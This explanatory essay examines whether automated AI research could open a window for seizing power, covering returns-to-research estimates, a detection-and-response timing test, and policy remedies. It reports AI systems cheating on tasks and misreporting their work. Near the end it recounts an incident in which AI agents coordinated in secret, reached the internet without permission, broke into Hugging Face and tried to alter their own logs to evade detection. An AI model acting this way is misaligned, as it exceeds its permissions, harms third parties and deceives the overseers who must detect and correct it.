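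Narayanan disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether people will stop AI from replacing human decision-makers. Narayanan expects organisations to keep people in charge, partly because AI is unreliable and somebody has to be accountable for its mistakes, and partly because voters and lawmakers will insist on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and states that keep slower human decision-makers to lose out to competitors. Both could be right at different times. While AI makes unpredictable errors, firms have a commercial reason to keep people involved. As AI becomes more reliable, that reason weakens, and human control depends increasingly on law.

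Slow diffusion of AI removes some opportunities to seize power, but it can also give a few office-holders and companies more lasting power each year, until a fairly minor scandal or security scare would be enough for one of them to take control. Courts and legislatures would have plenty of time to respond, but nothing would force them to act by a particular date.

Institutions would do best to act while people still hold the important jobs. A law requiring a person to sign an arrest warrant, certify an election result or pass on an order to open fire costs almost nothing today, because people already do these things. Once machines had taken over these jobs, the same law would require the government to hire and train thousands of people.

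## Could a seizure come before AI has spread widely?

A law that keeps people in charge of making arrests and running elections would do little against someone who obtained overwhelmingly capable AI before machines had taken over any of that work. Gradualists mostly measure how fast AI reaches firms, hospitals and households, but someone plotting to seize power needs AI in only one place, and a developer can use a new model before anyone else does. Whether that head start could grow large enough to matter depends mainly on whether AI can speed up AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if it can.

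### AI that builds better AI

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen. The group includes Samuel Hammond, Tom Davidson, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so some members have inside knowledge of the work and a commercial interest in it.

When AI systems take over research tasks and do them faster than people, the effect is like hiring more researchers. The larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues focus on software (the algorithms, data and code behind a model) because a company can start using an improved model to build the next one almost immediately, whereas new chip factories and data centres take years to build.

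The first half of this loop has begun. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 percent of its research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* says that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. But AI systems still cheat on some tasks and misreport their work. OpenAI has also admitted that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, according to Fortune (2026).

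Full automation would enlarge the workforce enormously. Language models produce text in small units called tokens, and OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ of them a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of

10¹³ / 500,000 = 20 million

researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for uncertainty. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and it uses computers that now serve OpenAI's customers.

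### The returns to research

More researchers don't always mean faster progress, because people find the easy ideas first and often duplicate one another's work. Economists summarise these effects in *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is how many times software quality doubles when research effort doubles.

If AI did all the research, doubling software quality would also double the research effort, for example by letting the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Progress would then accelerate if *r* were above 1, continue at a constant pace if *r* were exactly 1, and gradually slow if *r* were below 1.

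Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* from the history of three branches of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the average of the three, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, which is about the current pace, nine doublings would take

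4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, about a year and a half after full automation, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The calculation counts time only from the point when AI does all AI research, and it assumes *r* stays constant. The table's first row is Chan and colleagues' case. The other two rows start from the same 4.5 months but use invented values of *r*.

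| Value of *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.4 | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 1 | The same length | 3.4 years |
| About 0.8 | 31% longer | 12.5 years |

The lowest value is plausible. Two of Ho and Whitfill's three uncertainty ranges extend below it, and they warn that the data behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise. They measured research effort by counting authors on published papers. Computing power also grew quickly in the years they studied, so they may have credited software with gains that were possible only with bigger computers. However, most estimates of *r* would be higher if they included the improvements developers make to a model after its main training.

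### What could slow the loop

Besides diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues concede several bottlenecks:

- Researchers need computing power for experiments, however many AI workers they have.
- After 2028, the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even the current pace.
- Some research tasks may resist automation, and nobody has good data on which.
- Training a leading model can take three months or more.

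*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computers. The answer seems to depend on whether useful experiments must grow with the models. If they must, software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. In a later paper, Whitfill, Wu and seven co-authors call these findings inconclusive.

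Software progress could still accelerate greatly despite a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes one economic formula under which an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 12 days.

Slow training limits self-improvement in a different way. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares self-improvement to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker, where sound takes time to travel before each increase. He shows that if each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time, capability can't become infinite by a particular date, the way it does in some models, but it can still grow faster than exponentially.

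Ord also argues that faster progress widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which matters more for a seizure of power. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, a four-month lead makes the leader's software about 1.9 times as good. At ten times that pace, quality doubles almost nine times in four months, and the leader's software is about 470 times as good. Nobody knows how much political or military power such an advantage would bring.

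### Has progress started to feed itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that AI progress has not yet reached the point where it can keep accelerating without more people or computers. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

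Suppose researchers triple the efficiency of AI software, so that training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computing power. If they use the freed computing power to train a better model, past results suggest that it will score about seven points higher. Each tripling of efficiency has required research effort to roughly triple, so the loop sustains itself only if seven extra points make research about three times as productive. If each point raises productivity by 15 percent, seven points multiply it by about 2.7, which is nearly enough.

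To estimate the current figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At that rate, seven points multiply productivity by only 1.8, and the next tripling of efficiency takes longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure may be lower.

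The margin below the 15 percent threshold is probably smaller than it looks. Nine percent is an average over more than a year, and recent points have probably been worth more than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The threshold also assumes that the returns to research are exactly 1. With Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9, the threshold would fall to between 13 and 8 percent, though the two papers don't measure research effort in quite the same way.

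Cunningham and colleagues also expect politics to slow progress. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. Fewer data centres mean less computing power and less revenue to pay for more of it. But cancellations would do less to slow a software loop running on computers that a company already has.

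### A short lead and a lasting seizure

AI progress could accelerate without transforming the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one part of research until another part limits progress. Employment and productivity figures might look normal while one company gained by far the strongest hacking ability in the world. But plotters also have to judge whom to trust and when to act, and AI might improve much more slowly at those judgments.

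Even a temporary lead in AI could have permanent effects. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid change might give political elites a brief surge of *de facto* power (power they have in practice, whatever the law says), which they could use to capture institutions. They offer no historical cases, but Hitler did something similar in March 1933, when he used a possibly temporary advantage to pass the Enabling Act. A president with exclusive access to superior AI for a few months might use that time to replace judges or rewrite election rules, and could keep those gains after everyone else caught up.

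The strongest reason to doubt an early seizure is that people would still hold the jobs that let them refuse to take part. Chan and colleagues expect automating the state to reduce a usurper's need for human support only in the longer run. Before then, a company's leaders would have to hack weapons or deceive officers, and a president would have to rely on soldiers who might be as reluctant as South Korea's were in 2024. AI would have to spread into the army first, unless it was so capable that the army's refusal no longer mattered. That is much less diffusion than gradualists mean when they talk about the economy, but it still counts as diffusion, and outsiders might see it.

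### Decades of decisions in a few years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. It estimates that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or perhaps 10,000-fold after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Its conservative projection is that research effort would grow ten-million-fold.

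To show what this would mean for governments, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. For people whose thinking does not speed up, it would be like living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

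MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that governments cannot leave these problems to a future superintelligence, because people could seize power with AI of intermediate ability and would then control the superintelligence that came later. This danger would probably arrive before the danger of a takeover by AI alone, since it is easier for AI to help people who already have power than to seize power starting with none.

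Their projection depends on several trends continuing for years. Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. But seizing power requires far less than a century of inventions. Hacking a ministry or forging an order doesn't require new factories, so political dangers could arrive well before most of the medical and industrial benefits.

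### A timing test

An opening exists if an actor can gain an advantage and use it before others can detect it and respond. To make this more precise, start counting when the advantage begins to grow. Let *G* be the time the actor needs to gain it and *U* the time needed to use it. Let *D* be the time others take to detect what is happening and *R* the further time they need to respond. There is an opening if

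*G* + *U* < *D* + *R*

The table gives a fast case, a slow case and a variation on each. All the figures are assumptions, in months.

| Case | *G* | *U* | *D* | *R* | *G* + *U* | *D* + *R* | Opening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and secret | 17 | 1 | 14 | 6 | 18 | 20 | Yes |
| Fast, with regular reporting | 17 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 9 | No |
| Slow and noticed | 60 | 3 | 14 | 24 | 63 | 38 | No |
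| Slow and unnoticed | 60 | 3 | 48 | 24 | 63 | 72 | Yes |

In the fast case, a company fully automates its research in secret and builds its lead over the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Outsiders take 14 months to realise what is happening. A legislature takes another six to respond, about the time between the main requirements of California's SB 53 appearing in a bill and taking effect. The response therefore comes after 20 months, which is too late. Regular reports would cut detection to three months and close the opening. But if a war then delayed the response by ten months, detection and response would together take 19 months, and the opening would return.

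In the fast case, institutions keep working, but even a legislature that moves quickly by its own standards acts too late to prevent a seizure. AI could therefore create an opportunity to seize power without first causing the disorder that past usurpers exploited, although disorder would make a seizure easier.

The slow case gives a legislature years to act, but that makes it safe only if somebody notices what is happening. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a series of modest advances might never persuade people that something serious was happening. If people took four years instead of 14 months to agree that it was, a slow accumulation of power would pass the test too.

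A response has to be effective as well as timely. A court order is no use if nobody can enforce it. Anyone with something to hide will also try to lengthen *D*, as some AI systems have already tried to do. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, about 1,200 of its AI agents were assigned to work separately on hacking tests. They set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. People discovered this incident, but more capable systems might conceal their actions better.

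### What could close the gap

Rivals with similar AI can recognise an unusual advance sooner than a court can, and they have the means to resist it. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is modest at today's pace but could be huge if progress were ten times faster. Few people who download a model could also afford to run millions of copies of it. Competition therefore protects best before AI progress has accelerated much, and it protects only if the rivals don't join forces.

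Mandatory reporting could speed up detection, but Chan and colleagues find that existing rules either cover companies' internal use of AI poorly or don't specify what to report. They suggest that companies report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast software efficiency is improving, how they supervise their research systems, and what has gone wrong. Governments could also require auditors inside the companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have so far accepted only voluntarily.

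Triggers agreed in advance, like those Liu proposes, would speed up the response. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for example, a trigger for when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's figure for the share of work done with only high-level supervision rose by 25 percentage points in five months, and at the same rate it would pass 50 percent around January 2027. The two measures differ and the rise may not continue, but a government might have little time left to set such a trigger.

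AI could also help officials respond, by searching company reports for warning signs or helping a legislature check a president's legal claims in hours instead of weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants on sensitive work couldn't easily use the best models available to the public, and they recommended changing the rules and training staff before a crisis. But nobody yet knows how to make AI oversee other AI reliably. Officials would also be poorly protected if their only AI adviser came from the company they were investigating. Even with good advice, judges have to hear both sides and legislators have to vote, which limits how much AI can shorten *R*.

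The remaining option is to lengthen *G* by slowing the acceleration. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and ways to pause particular research in a data centre. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting the acceleration earlier, so that developers use up some of the easy software improvements sooner and the fastest period is less extreme. This would be a gamble, since it would also bring the danger forward.

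A government with the power to pause AI research could abuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that the government might slow every company except a favoured one, which would give that company, and perhaps the president who favoured it, the kind of lead the pause was meant to prevent. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring any pause to apply to all the leading developers, including the government's own projects, and to expire unless legislators vote to extend it.
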